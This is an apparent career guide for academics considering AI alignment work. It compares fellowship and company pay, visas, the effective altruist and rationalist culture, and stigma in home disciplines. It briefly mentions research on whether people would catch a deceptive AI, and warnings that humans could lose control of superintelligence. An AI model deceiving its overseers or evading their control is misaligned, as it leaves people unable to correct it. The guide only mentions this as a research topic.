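Published fellowship rates vary widely. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and pays $7,680 a month during an extension, equivalent to $92,160 a year. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, but the programme lasts four months. The pay range of the MATS Residency is the best guide to what a non-profit will pay an experienced researcher.

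Company pay is harder to establish. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A $50,000 stipend would imply a salary of about $250,000. Companies usually add shares, which can be worth more than the salary, but employees may not be able to sell them at today's price.

Suppose the professor has a partner who doesn't work and two children. The family pays $2,200 a month for a house in a university town and would pay $5,000 for a three-bedroom home in the Bay Area. Taxes take 30% of every salary. These are assumed round figures, and the flat rate overstates tax on the smallest incomes and understates it on the largest.

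| Post | Pay for a year | After tax | Housing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full professor, staying in the university town | $180,000 | $126,000 | $26,400 | $99,600 |
| Fellow, at the MATS extension rate | $92,160 | $64,500 | $60,000 | $4,500 |
| Non-profit researcher, bottom of the Residency range | $155,000 | $108,500 | $60,000 | $48,500 |
| Non-profit researcher, top of the range | $285,000 | $199,500 | $60,000 | $139,500 |
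| Company researcher, before shares | $250,000 | $175,000 | $60,000 | $115,000 |

She would need about $228,000 in the Bay Area to be as well off as she is now. The fellowship would leave her family less than $400 a month after rent, so it makes sense only if she has savings or a partner's income, or if her family doesn't move with her. A salary at the bottom of the non-profit range would halve what the family has left after rent. The company would pay slightly more than the university, and possibly much more counting shares.

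An associate professor earning $110,000 in the same town would do better. She has about $50,600 left after housing, so even a salary at the bottom of the non-profit range would leave her only slightly worse off. A professor who already rents in Berkeley on $180,000 has $66,000 left after housing and would gain from any non-profit salary above $180,000. Professors of economics or business often earn well over $180,000, so most non-profit posts would mean a pay cut for them.

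The pattern in London is similar, but salaries are lower. A British professor on £95,000 who pays £1,400 a month for housing has £49,700 left after the same 30% tax. To have the same amount left while paying £3,000 a month for a family home in London, she would need about £122,000. Anthropic's London rate of £2,310 a week is close to that on an annual basis, but lasts only four months. Pivotal pays senior fellows £8,000 for nine weeks, plus £2,000 towards housing for those from outside London, so a professor would treat the fellowship as a paid summer. An American professor on a nine-month contract could accept it without losing salary, but it might replace summer pay from a grant.

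### Two regions and two careers

Transformer describes the field as concentrated in London and the Bay Area, with funders and researchers working in the same few buildings. The choice is harder for couples with two careers than the table suggests. If the professor's partner earns $80,000 at home and can't find work after the move, the professor would need $308,000 to keep the family as well off, which is more than the top of the Residency range. Partners who work in software or finance will probably find jobs in either region, perhaps better ones, but a judge, a doctor with a local licence or a second professor may not.

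Remote work suits some posts better than others. A theorist who proves theorems about debate can do most of the work from anywhere, and Scott Aaronson worked for OpenAI mostly from Texas. Experimenters can run models remotely too, but they miss the conversations in which colleagues mention what they tried and abandoned. The MATS Residency requires about 17 weeks a year in the office. A professor with school-age children might manage that in two-week blocks, but would have to pay a second rent or many hotel bills.

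Distance matters more for a newcomer than for Aaronson, whom OpenAI's safety team already knew by reputation. If teams hire people they have already worked with, a researcher who is never in the office has fewer chances to become one of them. It may be worth spending the first few months in person and negotiating remote work afterwards.

### Visas for the United States

A researcher who is neither American nor a permanent resident also needs permission to work in the United States. Most companies use the H-1B visa for skilled workers, which generally lasts up to six years. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker who had to enter from abroad. Universities were not exempt, and MIT's *Updated USCIS guidance on H-1B petitions* listed for its departments which petitions would trigger the payment. Employers did not have to pay for someone already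 in the country who changed from another visa.

Courts have since stopped the government from collecting the fee. In June 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Trump still extended it for another year in September. On September 30 a judge in California also blocked the agencies from enforcing it until they follow the normal rulemaking procedure (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The immigration service says it intends to collect the money if the courts lift the relevant order, so an employer that files now may have to pay the fee later.

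The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which was not yet final in mid-November, according to Pabian Law (2026). It would apply to certain petitions that count towards the annual limit of roughly 85,000 visas, including those for people already in the country. Universities, and non-profits whose main business is research, are outside that limit, so they should not have to pay the fee if the rule keeps its present form, but AI companies would.

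The annual limit also affects scientists who are already in America. A foreign professor on a university's H-1B visa usually has to go through the yearly selection before she can move to a company, even after ten years in the country. Since December 2025 the selection has favoured higher salaries instead of being a plain lottery, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). This should help senior researchers at frontier companies, but non-profits that don't qualify for the exemption will be at a disadvantage. A professor who keeps her university post can normally add a second H-1B job at a company without entering the selection, which is a further argument for a joint post.

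A researcher who wants to settle permanently in the United States needs a green card, and most employers begin the application by showing that they could not find a suitable American worker. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that in October the government suspended that process for eight technology and consulting firms, including Microsoft. None of the eight is mainly an AI laboratory, but the measure shows that an employer can quickly lose the ability to sponsor its staff.

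The O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", avoids the annual limit and both fees. Applicants without a major prize have to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as judging other people's work, publishing scholarly articles or making original contributions of major significance. Many full professors can do so. But the visa is for continuing to work in the area where the person has shown this ability, which can be a problem for researchers from other fields. Officials may ask how a memory researcher's expertise relates to a job at a company that builds chatbots. Her petition should describe the job as experimental psychology applied to AI, provided that is accurate, and include letters that explain the connection.

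Fellows often come on a J-1 exchange visa, and MATS helps with these. *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge struck down a rule that would have limited J-1 stays to four years, though the rule would hardly have affected a one-year fellowship. More important, some J-1 holders, including many whose governments paid for the visit, must spend two years in their home country before they can take an H-1B job or get a green card. A scientist who hopes a fellowship will lead to a job should check whether this requirement applies before choosing the visa.

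| Route | Who has to apply | Can a partner work? | Likely difficulty for an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B at a company | The employer | Usually only late in a green card application | The yearly selection, and a possible new fee |
| H-1B at a university or research non-profit | The employer | As above | The $100,000 payment for people abroad, if the courts allow it again |
| O-1A | An employer or agent | No | Showing that alignment falls within the area of proven ability |
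| J-1 | A sponsoring programme | Usually, after getting permission | Two years at home afterwards, for some |
| UK Global Talent | The researcher | Yes | Endorsement, and high costs paid in advance |

The column about partners can matter more than the others. If a household needs two incomes in the Bay Area, the visa easiest for the scientist to get may bar her partner from working.

### Visas for Britain

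The UK's Global Talent visa suits an outside researcher better than any American route. It doesn't tie her to an employer, so she can join a non-profit, leave after a year and move to a university without needing permission. Her partner can work from the start. To qualify, she needs either a prize from an approved list or an endorsement, which for academics usually comes through a body such as the Royal Society or the British Academy. These bodies judge people within established disciplines, so a psychologist would apply as a psychologist, using the same record that safety organisations find hard to assess, and would not need to mention her interest in alignment.

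Cost is the main drawback, because most applicants pay the health charge for the whole stay at once. At the rates set in 2024, a family of four staying five years would pay about £18,000 for the health charge alone. Some employers refund it, and applicants can reasonably ask about this before accepting an offer.

Short visits are simpler, but the visa still takes time. GovAI sponsors three-month visas for its summer fellows, who have to stay in the country where they apply while officials process their applications. A professor with a conference abroad in May might have to choose between the conference and the fellowship.

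## Working among effective altruists and rationalists

A researcher who moves to Berkeley or London for an alignment post often joins a social circle as well as a team. Many people in it are effective altruists, rationalists, or both. Rationalists belong to the community that grew up around LessWrong and its advice on how to reason. Both groups took AI risk seriously long before most universities did, and the field still has many of their habits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view members of both groups as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

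### Habits a newcomer will notice

People in this circle put numbers on beliefs that most scholars would express in words. A colleague may mention over lunch that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and ask for yours. They would say that "likely" means different things to different people, whereas numbers show how much two people disagree and let forecasters check their record later. The habit has reached the US Senate, where Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at a forum on AI asking people for their "p(doom)", as Hendrix (2024) recalls in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast discussion among critics of the field. Numbers are most useful for forecasts that can be checked soon. Someone who gives 20% to fifty events this year can see in December whether about ten of them happened, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction this way.

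Forum posts often open with an "epistemic status" line, in which the author says how sure they are and how much work they did, for example that they spent one afternoon on the question. This lets people share rough ideas without misleading anyone, but an academic who skips the line may mistake a guess for a finding. The label does not replace independent checking, and the small pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found no such checking in any paper it examined.

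Members criticize bluntly and with little regard for rank, because they think an argument is right or wrong whoever makes it. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the forum post that called for more peer-reviewed work, dismissed the idea that academia has a good track record as "wrong for stuff like ML" (machine learning). The same person admitted to not understanding AI safety very deeply. Professors used to deferential questions after a seminar may find this rude, though some may find it a relief.

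The sense of urgency comes from short timelines. If human-level AI may arrive within a few years, a careful five-year project could finish too late to matter. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who has studied the community, told Hendrix that the urgency is "manufactured" and pushes politicians to focus on speculative risks. Whether she is right depends on forecasts that experts dispute. A newcomer can at least ask which decision a deadline affects, since some work seems urgent only because the people around them are in a hurry.

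Academics often defend a project by saying it is interesting, but effective altruists ask how much good it would do, because time and money spent on one problem are not available for another. This reasoning can lead to odd conclusions. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about recruiting people to the field, describes the argument that someone who brings in two others has doubled their impact. The post jokingly calls this a "pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

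Work and private life also overlap. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a frontier company. Some people in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online only to one another. According to the article, this is partly because a small field that worked almost alone for nearly a decade needed people who trusted one another and shared information freely. Academics often marry academics too. But a newcomer who criticises a project at work may be criticising a housemate's employer or a friend's partner without knowing it. A researcher who goes home to her children at six will miss conversations that happen over dinner.

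### What Ahmed and colleagues found

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people create and maintain the AI safety community through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the distant future) and other overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Because members now work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and colleagues expect them to keep influencing how the world discusses AI. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed's work among criticisms that these ties make members think alike and exclude outsiders.

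Ahmed told Hendrix some of what prompted the study. She had known of the community since graduate school at Berkeley, and she began the research in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to make the community more powerful. Some computer science professors used his fund's grants to buy time away from teaching and regarded them as ordinary. People wearing effective altruist merchandise told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." She and her colleagues also saw forum users suggest leaving out a project's links to effective altruism, so an outsider invited to a workshop can reasonably ask who is paying for it.

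The study is better evidence that a close community exists than that it makes up the whole field. The community recruits through forums, career advice and prizes, so anyone who looks there will find people with shared aims and can easily miss researchers who never use them. The paper also appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work, partly because several of their papers had struggled to get published elsewhere. These critics of an inward-looking field thus relied on sympathetic reviewers too. On the other hand, when someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the thread drew three comments, and none addressed the argument.

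The movements' own surveys partly support this picture. About 2,000 people answered the 2020 effective altruism survey. Roughly 70% were men, about three-quarters were white, and the median age was 27. LessWrong's surveys have usually found an even larger majority of men. In the 2019 effective altruism survey, around 80% of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong, compared with about 30% of academic philosophers in a 2020 survey. Agreement on moral theory is closer than similarity in age or sex to what Ahmed and colleagues had in mind.

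These respondents chose to take part, and many effective altruists don't work on AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to who does alignment research. How unfamiliar the community feels will also depend on a researcher's home field. In the United States, women earn fewer than a quarter of doctorates in computer science but more than two-thirds of those in psychology. A computer scientist may not notice the balance of men and women at a safety workshop, while a 50-year-old psychologist may notice both that and the age difference.

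### Feeling pressed by the numbers

Some people first hear the case for AI safety as a calculation about future lives. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that Earth could support at least 10^16 of them. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average (10^16 × 10^-8), which makes almost any other use of a person's time look trivial.

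Critics compare this reasoning to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises you a vast fortune tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. You don't believe him, but if the promised fortune is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile. *The role of academia in AI Safety* describes how its author felt "Pascal mugged" on first hearing the case for AI safety, but still came to support the work. The post recommends starting instead from the ordinary wish that powerful systems should understand what people want. One commenter liked this approach mainly because it would make people easier to convince about existential risk later. An academic who discovered that motive after joining could fairly feel misled.

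Insiders can reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities, because many of them put the risk at several per cent or more. They also don't need to count future lives. If 10,000 researchers together reduced the risk by one percentage point, each would account on average for a one-in-a-million reduction, or about 8,000 expected lives among the 8 billion people alive now. People accept similar reasoning about voting and medical research. Like Gowers's estimate, this assumes that the work helps, and a researcher who doubts that can reasonably decline to join.

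### Feeling out of place

Discomfort in AI research can have other causes. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe how they came to feel like outsiders as computer science students. The three are now graduate students at Cornell and Stanford. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of conversation about their experiences, looked for common themes and wrote up three episodes.

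In one assignment for an introductory data science course, students had to delete unusual patients from a set of medical records before using it to predict insurance risk. Raman and colleagues realised that people like them were among those they had to delete. The assignment included a discussion question about this but then continued as before, and an automatic grader left them no way to object. At the time they put their unease down to inexperience. They identify "busyness", the constant demand for speed, as part of the problem because it leaves no time to return to such doubts.

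Their paper is about AI research in general and doesn't examine effective altruists, and three co-authors with similar views can't show how common the experience is. But urgency could have the same effect on an outside researcher in alignment. A tenured professor is much freer to object than a student, yet she is a beginner again and may also blame her own inexperience when something seems wrong. Raman and colleagues felt less isolated after comparing their experiences, so it could help her to stay in touch with another newcomer.

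### Safety and ethics, seen from the social sciences

Sociologists, lawyers and anthropologists who study AI are more likely to know the AI ethics literature than the AI safety literature. If they move towards alignment, they enter an existing dispute between the two fields. The comparison below draws on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared the two fields' papers, and on Roytburg and Miller, who also describe the fields' origins.

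| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual roots | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, effective altruism | Critical theory, studies of science and technology, applied ethics |
| Typical concerns | Catastrophe, unintended goals, technical failure | Discrimination, injustice, decisions that people can't appeal |
| Typical remedies | Interpretability, monitoring, training methods | Participation by affected people, fairness, regulation |
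| The alignment question | Is the system under control? | Whose values does it serve? |
| Complaint about the other side | Its recommendations are too vague to build into a system | Its speculative risks take money and attention from present harms |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers handle the divide. Some attack the other side, some avoid the subject, and some share conferences without really talking to each other. A few work together on shared problems while stating openly where they disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend this last approach and warn that personal attacks confuse and alienate newcomers, who encounter hostility before they understand the disagreement. This seems plausible, but they compared titles and abstracts and didn't interview newcomers.

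The finding that 83% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics may make the gap between the two fields look wider than it is. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. That measure is generous, since a single paper with both safety and ethics keywords is enough to qualify.

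They also found that 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure was still 53% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, against 21.5% expected by chance.

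According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety papers have become more like ethics papers over the years, although AI writing tools may also be making everyone's prose more alike. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. A social scientist could work on one of these problems without choosing a camp. How people come to trust AI too much is a good example, because ethics researchers study it directly and safety researchers need to understand it for oversight.

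Social scientists may already be doing AI safety research, depending on the definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a project counts if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, a study of racist hiring software counts. But they observe that safety researchers and organisations often don't talk about their field this way, so a newcomer who relies on the broad definition may still confuse colleagues.

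### What members say in its favour

The community's best defence is that it listened to people whom universities would have ignored. Yudkowsky never went to college, and pseudonymous writers have contributed methods that academics now use. A psychologist also benefits when nobody minds that her doctorate is in another subject, but her seniority won't earn her much patience either.

Members also take pride in changing their minds, and sometimes do so in public. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggested that academics are better placed to solve well-defined problems. After another listed counterexamples from companies and independent researchers, the first replied "Fair points" and conceded that the comment should have covered industry too. Members also criticise their own community. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to get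 outside their echo chamber and cites the philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of the movement, on the value of academic publishing. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing conclusions they don't understand.

A community that is open to criticism from its members isn't necessarily open to outside expertise. In the thread about academia, one commenter argued that if effective altruists who had specialised in alignment for years were badly confused about it, "academia will be even more confused". That may be true of the alignment problem as a whole, but it is much less likely to be true of questions such as how to run an experiment on human judgement, and newcomers will probably be taken more seriously on those.

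### How much of this still holds in 2026

Effective altruists and rationalists are now a smaller part of the field. Saphra told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Most safety papers accepted at the main conferences this year have no traceable link to an established safety organisation or funder. A psychologist with a British government grant could finish her project without meeting an effective altruist, except perhaps a collaborator.

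But the old route into the field is still open. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reports on a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania whose members hope to rescue humanity from AI. Ahmed and colleagues' argument about dispersed members also implies that the move into companies and government institutes may have spread the community's habits instead of diluting them. However, Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and is now a fierce critic, told Hendrix that some people at Google DeepMind reject the movements' worldview.

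Nobody appears to have counted how many staff at companies or government institutes consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists. The description above probably fits Berkeley's non-profits and training programmes best and university departments least. Company teams are likely to vary a good deal, so it is worth asking a prospective colleague what people do after work.

### Taking part without joining

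A researcher can work on alignment without adopting the community's beliefs or social life. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* concedes that people may do useful work without their own understanding of why AI safety matters. It helps to settle a few things in advance:

- When asked for a probability of doom, it is fine to say that you don't have one, or to name the claim you doubt most. Either is more informative than an invented number.
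- One collaborator who reads the forums can pass on the few posts that matter.
- Conferences that welcome both safety and ethics researchers, such as IASEAI's, don't expect visitors to share a worldview.
- Dinners, group houses and retreats are optional, and someone with a family has an easy reason to decline.

Researchers who stay outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities mainly miss out on informal knowledge. People hear at dinner that an experiment failed, or that another team will publish the same idea next month, and much of this never reaches a paper. Outsiders also get slower criticism of half-formed ideas and fewer recommendations that lead to jobs. Regular visits can make up for some of this, especially if they use them to show people unfinished work.

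She will also have less influence over what the community believes. If she thinks its members misunderstand human judgement, a psychology journal is a poor place to tell them. She would do better to post a short version of her argument on the forum under her own name, say honestly how confident she is, and set aside a few hours to answer comments.

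## Protecting one's standing in the home discipline

Colleagues in their home discipline may link researchers with effective altruists and rationalists even if the researchers keep their distance from both. A psychologist who mentions her alignment grant at a faculty lunch may hear a joke about killer robots. The joke does her little harm, but she depends on the same colleagues for promotion letters, referee reports and votes on new posts.

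### Stigma and honest disagreement

People may think less of a researcher for choosing alignment, whatever the quality of the work. A referee may take one sentence about AI catastrophe as a sign of poor judgement and read the rest of the paper with suspicion. Senior staff may advise students to find another supervisor. Colleagues may also assume that anyone funded by effective altruists shares their beliefs.

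Better evidence could change the mind of an economist who thinks bottlenecks will slow AI down, or of a referee who notices a missing control condition. One way to distinguish such disagreement from concern about reputation is to ask a critic which step of the argument they doubt. Someone who can name a step probably disagrees honestly, while someone who replies that serious people don't work on this is talking about reputation. Disagreement and concern about reputation often occur together, since a person who thinks the risk is negligible will wonder why a colleague spends years on it. Researchers who change subject also tend to get fewer citations whatever the new topic is, so a quiet reception doesn't prove stigma.

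Most of the evidence for stigma consists of impressions. David Krueger's remark that academics long thought alignment "very fringe" and Naomi Saphra's comparison with religious recruiters both come from AI researchers describing their own discipline, and neither is based on quantitative data.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post, tries to estimate how much AI academics contribute to safety through work that isn't labelled as such. The doctoral student who wrote it mentions in the notes having met several academics who were interested in alignment but showed no public sign of it. The student suggests they may have been saving their "weirdness points", the limited number of odd opinions that colleagues will tolerate from one person. They may also have had nothing to publish. But if the guess is right, counts of people in the field miss some senior supporters. Psychologists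 call a related situation pluralistic ignorance, in which five members of a faculty, for example, could each keep quiet because they think the other four would laugh.

Researchers could measure stigma more directly by sending referees the same manuscript with and without a paragraph on catastrophic risk and comparing the scores. Recollections can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of a weak paper this way.

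### What AI academics said in 2022

Two sets of conversations held before the release of ChatGPT give more detail. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, including short chats at a poster and invited talks. Marius Hobbhahn, now at Apollo Research, held them while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen, mostly with other doctoral students and with only a handful of professors.

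Hobbhahn found most people more open to alignment than he had expected, but postdoctoral researchers and professors were the quickest to dismiss it. He offers three possible reasons: their status depended on their existing field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had watched earlier waves of AI hype fade. Only the first concerns reputation. Disappointment with past hype is a fair reason for doubt, although progress since 2022 has weakened it. An analysis of an AI Impacts survey also found more sympathy for alignment among researchers with five or fewer years of experience, so the pattern probably wasn't limited to Hobbhahn's sample.

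The academics he met knew that working on safety could hurt their careers, because they might struggle to publish or to be taken seriously. They cared most about ways to combine safety work with an academic career. Even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on.

Hobbhahn found that people took him less seriously when he opened conversations with extinction, and some suspected him of wanting attention. He did better when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing why a network behaves as it does. Many of these conversations turned to extinction anyway after half an hour. He eventually stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers were worried. He wrote that being pressed to agree can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses, a comparison similar to Saphra's.

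Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, choosing 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. They were divided on whether the main arguments for worrying were valid.

Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others tended to say that the problem wasn't theirs to solve, that they wanted to see examples in current systems, or that they weren't close enough to the forefront. Fear of ridicule was not among the main reasons, though people may hesitate to admit it to an interviewer. Gates was also less likely to ask people who had rejected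 the arguments, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest.

When Gates's team contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. In Hobbhahn's experience, too, conversations changed people's opinions much more often than their research.

Both sets of conversations are now dated, and in both the questioner hoped to interest the other person in the risk. They also cover only the field of AI, where people can at least follow the technical argument. There is a little evidence from outside it. A lecturer who had taught AI safety to undergraduates, mostly in psychology, and discussed it with 30 to 50 academics over six years said that almost all of Hobbhahn's account sounded familiar.

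### Claims that experts find naive

In warning about how LessWrong looks to established researchers, Krueger said its users are at the peak of "mount stupid". The phrase comes from a popular drawing of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know very little about a subject are the most confident. Transformer cites the claim that AIs will be rational agents and the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do.

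An economist will recognise rational agents as a modelling assumption that works for some purposes and fails for others, and may be surprised to see it used as a forecast. The idea about imagined AIs draws on decision theory, but a colleague unfamiliar with that background will probably take it for science fiction. Krueger complained that the arguments depended on unstated assumptions, though he thought many contained important intuitions that a more formal version could rescue. Another forum user replied that people should be free to sketch an idea first and worry about looking foolish later. That is reasonable when readers know they are reading a sketch, but a sceptical colleague who follows a link may not realise this.

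The forum format adds to the problem. Someone who had shown forum articles to machine-learning researchers reported that a typical response was that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended to take papers seriously, even unreviewed preprints, but not blog posts. An outside researcher who wants to explain the field to a dean should therefore send a paper.

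Some alignment researchers look down on academics in return. One commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 LessWrong post, predicted that academic safety research would have flaws that a seasoned LessWrong reader would quickly notice and many academics would miss. A newcomer can therefore have low standing in both the home discipline and alignment for a while.

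### The ideological critique

Other critics object to where alignment's ideas come from. In 2024 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published a paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by greatly extending their lives, and extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have similar hopes.

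Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can develop safety procedures for, instead of one system meant to do everything.

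DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to TIME, the institute also studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom the industry depends. The critique is therefore partly a complaint about whose problems get attention, and many social scientists share that complaint without accepting the paper's historical account.

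Ozy Brennan replied in Asterisk with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which questions whether the label is informative. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as though they held all of them, even though an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. An idea's origins are also a weak guide to whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, both promoted eugenics, yet psychologists of every political view still calculate correlations.

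The point about origins addresses only half of the critique, because Gebru and Torres also say that the attitudes persist, and LessWrong has hosted posts on "techno-eugenics". One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that critics sometimes misdescribe the movement, but thought members would do better to work on the weak points of their moral theories than get upset about it.

Gebru and Torres mainly attack the attempt to build AGI. Their argument affects alignment researchers most when companies use the research to justify that attempt. A theorem about debate, or an experiment on how people supervise machines, doesn't depend on any of the seven beliefs. Researchers in sociology or the humanities will probably hear the critique more often than those in physics. Those who hear it can answer by stating which of the beliefs they hold, who pays them and who would benefit from the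 work.

### What has changed since

In computer science, the stigma has faded quickly. In the 2023 LessWrong post, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam thought it worth reporting that one faculty member was planning a course that would cover scalable oversight and that four others were reading about existential safety with an "open mind". About two years later, safety had become the "hot topic" that Saphra described, and a computer scientist who takes it up now is more likely to seem fashionable than strange.

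But the popularity of "safety" doesn't mean that colleagues respect work on catastrophe. One commenter on the Amsterdam student's post pointed out that academics usually use the word for nearer problems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make bombs or a car from hitting pedestrians. The commenter also thought purely theoretical papers on extinction were harder to publish in established venues.

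Public warnings by senior figures have also made it harder to call the concern fringe. Axios reported in September 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist with a Nobel Prize in physics, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment became more robust.

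According to Axios, many people saw Evan Hubinger's warning as either a public-relations blunder or "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. As a result, a colleague who would once have thought the psychologist gullible may now think she is helping to sell a product. The subject is also becoming political, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. That will help her in some departments but not in others.

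Signs of change in other disciplines are more scattered. The clearest are in mathematics, where Tsimerman has an institute and Gowers has decided to advise it. Others include Charles Jones's work on the economics of AI risk, the warning about "evolvable AI" in PNAS, and the article in Philosophical Studies. Summerfield entered the subject as a critic of its methods, so he ran little risk of being mistaken for a believer.

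These examples show that researchers can write about AI risk using the methods of their home field and publish the work in respectable venues. They are weaker evidence of how an ordinary department treats an associate professor who does the same. A Fields medallist is unlikely to be dismissed as a crank, and most of the others also had secure reputations before they began.

### Three ways to describe the same study

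How much stigma a researcher faces depends partly on how she presents the work. A psychologist might, for example, study whether people notice when an AI model gives evasive answers.

| Presentation | What she might call the study | Reach in psychology | Reach in alignment | Cost in candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home field's terms | How people detect evasive answers | Widest, since referees need no opinion about AI | Small, unless she also writes a version for the forums | Leaves out why she chose the question |
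| AI safety | How well people supervise AI systems | Good | Good | Some readers will assume she means only present harms |
| Catastrophic risk | Whether people would catch a deceptive AI in time to prevent a disaster | Narrowest, and discussion may turn to extinction instead of the data | Good | None, if she says how uncertain she is |

Describing alignment work in the home field's terms best protects a researcher's standing there, but alignment researchers may undervalue the work as a result. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* assumed that ordinary academic work in neighbouring areas is 80% less useful for alignment than work aimed directly at it. A commenter thought the discount should be even larger, because the core problems need people's full attention. Both views are guesses, and the author had little confidence in the 80% figure. Still, if a psychologist keeps adjusting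 her question to please referees in her field, it may stop being useful to an alignment team.

The term "safety" is a convenient compromise, but it is vague. Hobbhahn met people who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. One reader argued that not mentioning extinction in presentations would let such misunderstandings persist. Hobbhahn replied that he only advised against starting with it.

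Wording matters for researchers who do talk about catastrophe. Hobbhahn thought it more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction and that experts are very uncertain than to say that everyone will die. The lecturer with the psychology students added that the moral and political framing often needs to suit the listener. Adapting the framing is sensible when it means choosing which true thing to say first, but it goes wrong when a researcher tells one group that she works on discrimination and another that she works on extinction, since the two groups may talk to each other.

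Scientists don't normally explain in their papers why they care about their subject. But silence about a motive is misleading when the other person would decide differently if they knew it. A collaborator who puts her name on the project should hear the full reason for it. The motive is also hard to hide, because the acknowledgements will name the funder and anyone can look up what the funder supports. A psychologist with such a grant would do better to tell her head of department herself before it is announced.

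As funding for alignment has grown, so has the temptation to present existing work as safety research without changing much. Hobbhahn noticed that many academics wanted to do this, and admitted having done it too. A biologist who rewrites an old proposal with "alignment" in the title may win a grant, but will probably lose the respect of people in both fields who read the results.

Students especially need candid advice because they have the least protection. A professor who warns a student that an alignment thesis could hurt her chances of a psychology post may be passing on a prejudice, but may also be right. The professor can reduce the risk by making sure the thesis includes work that a psychology department would hire for.
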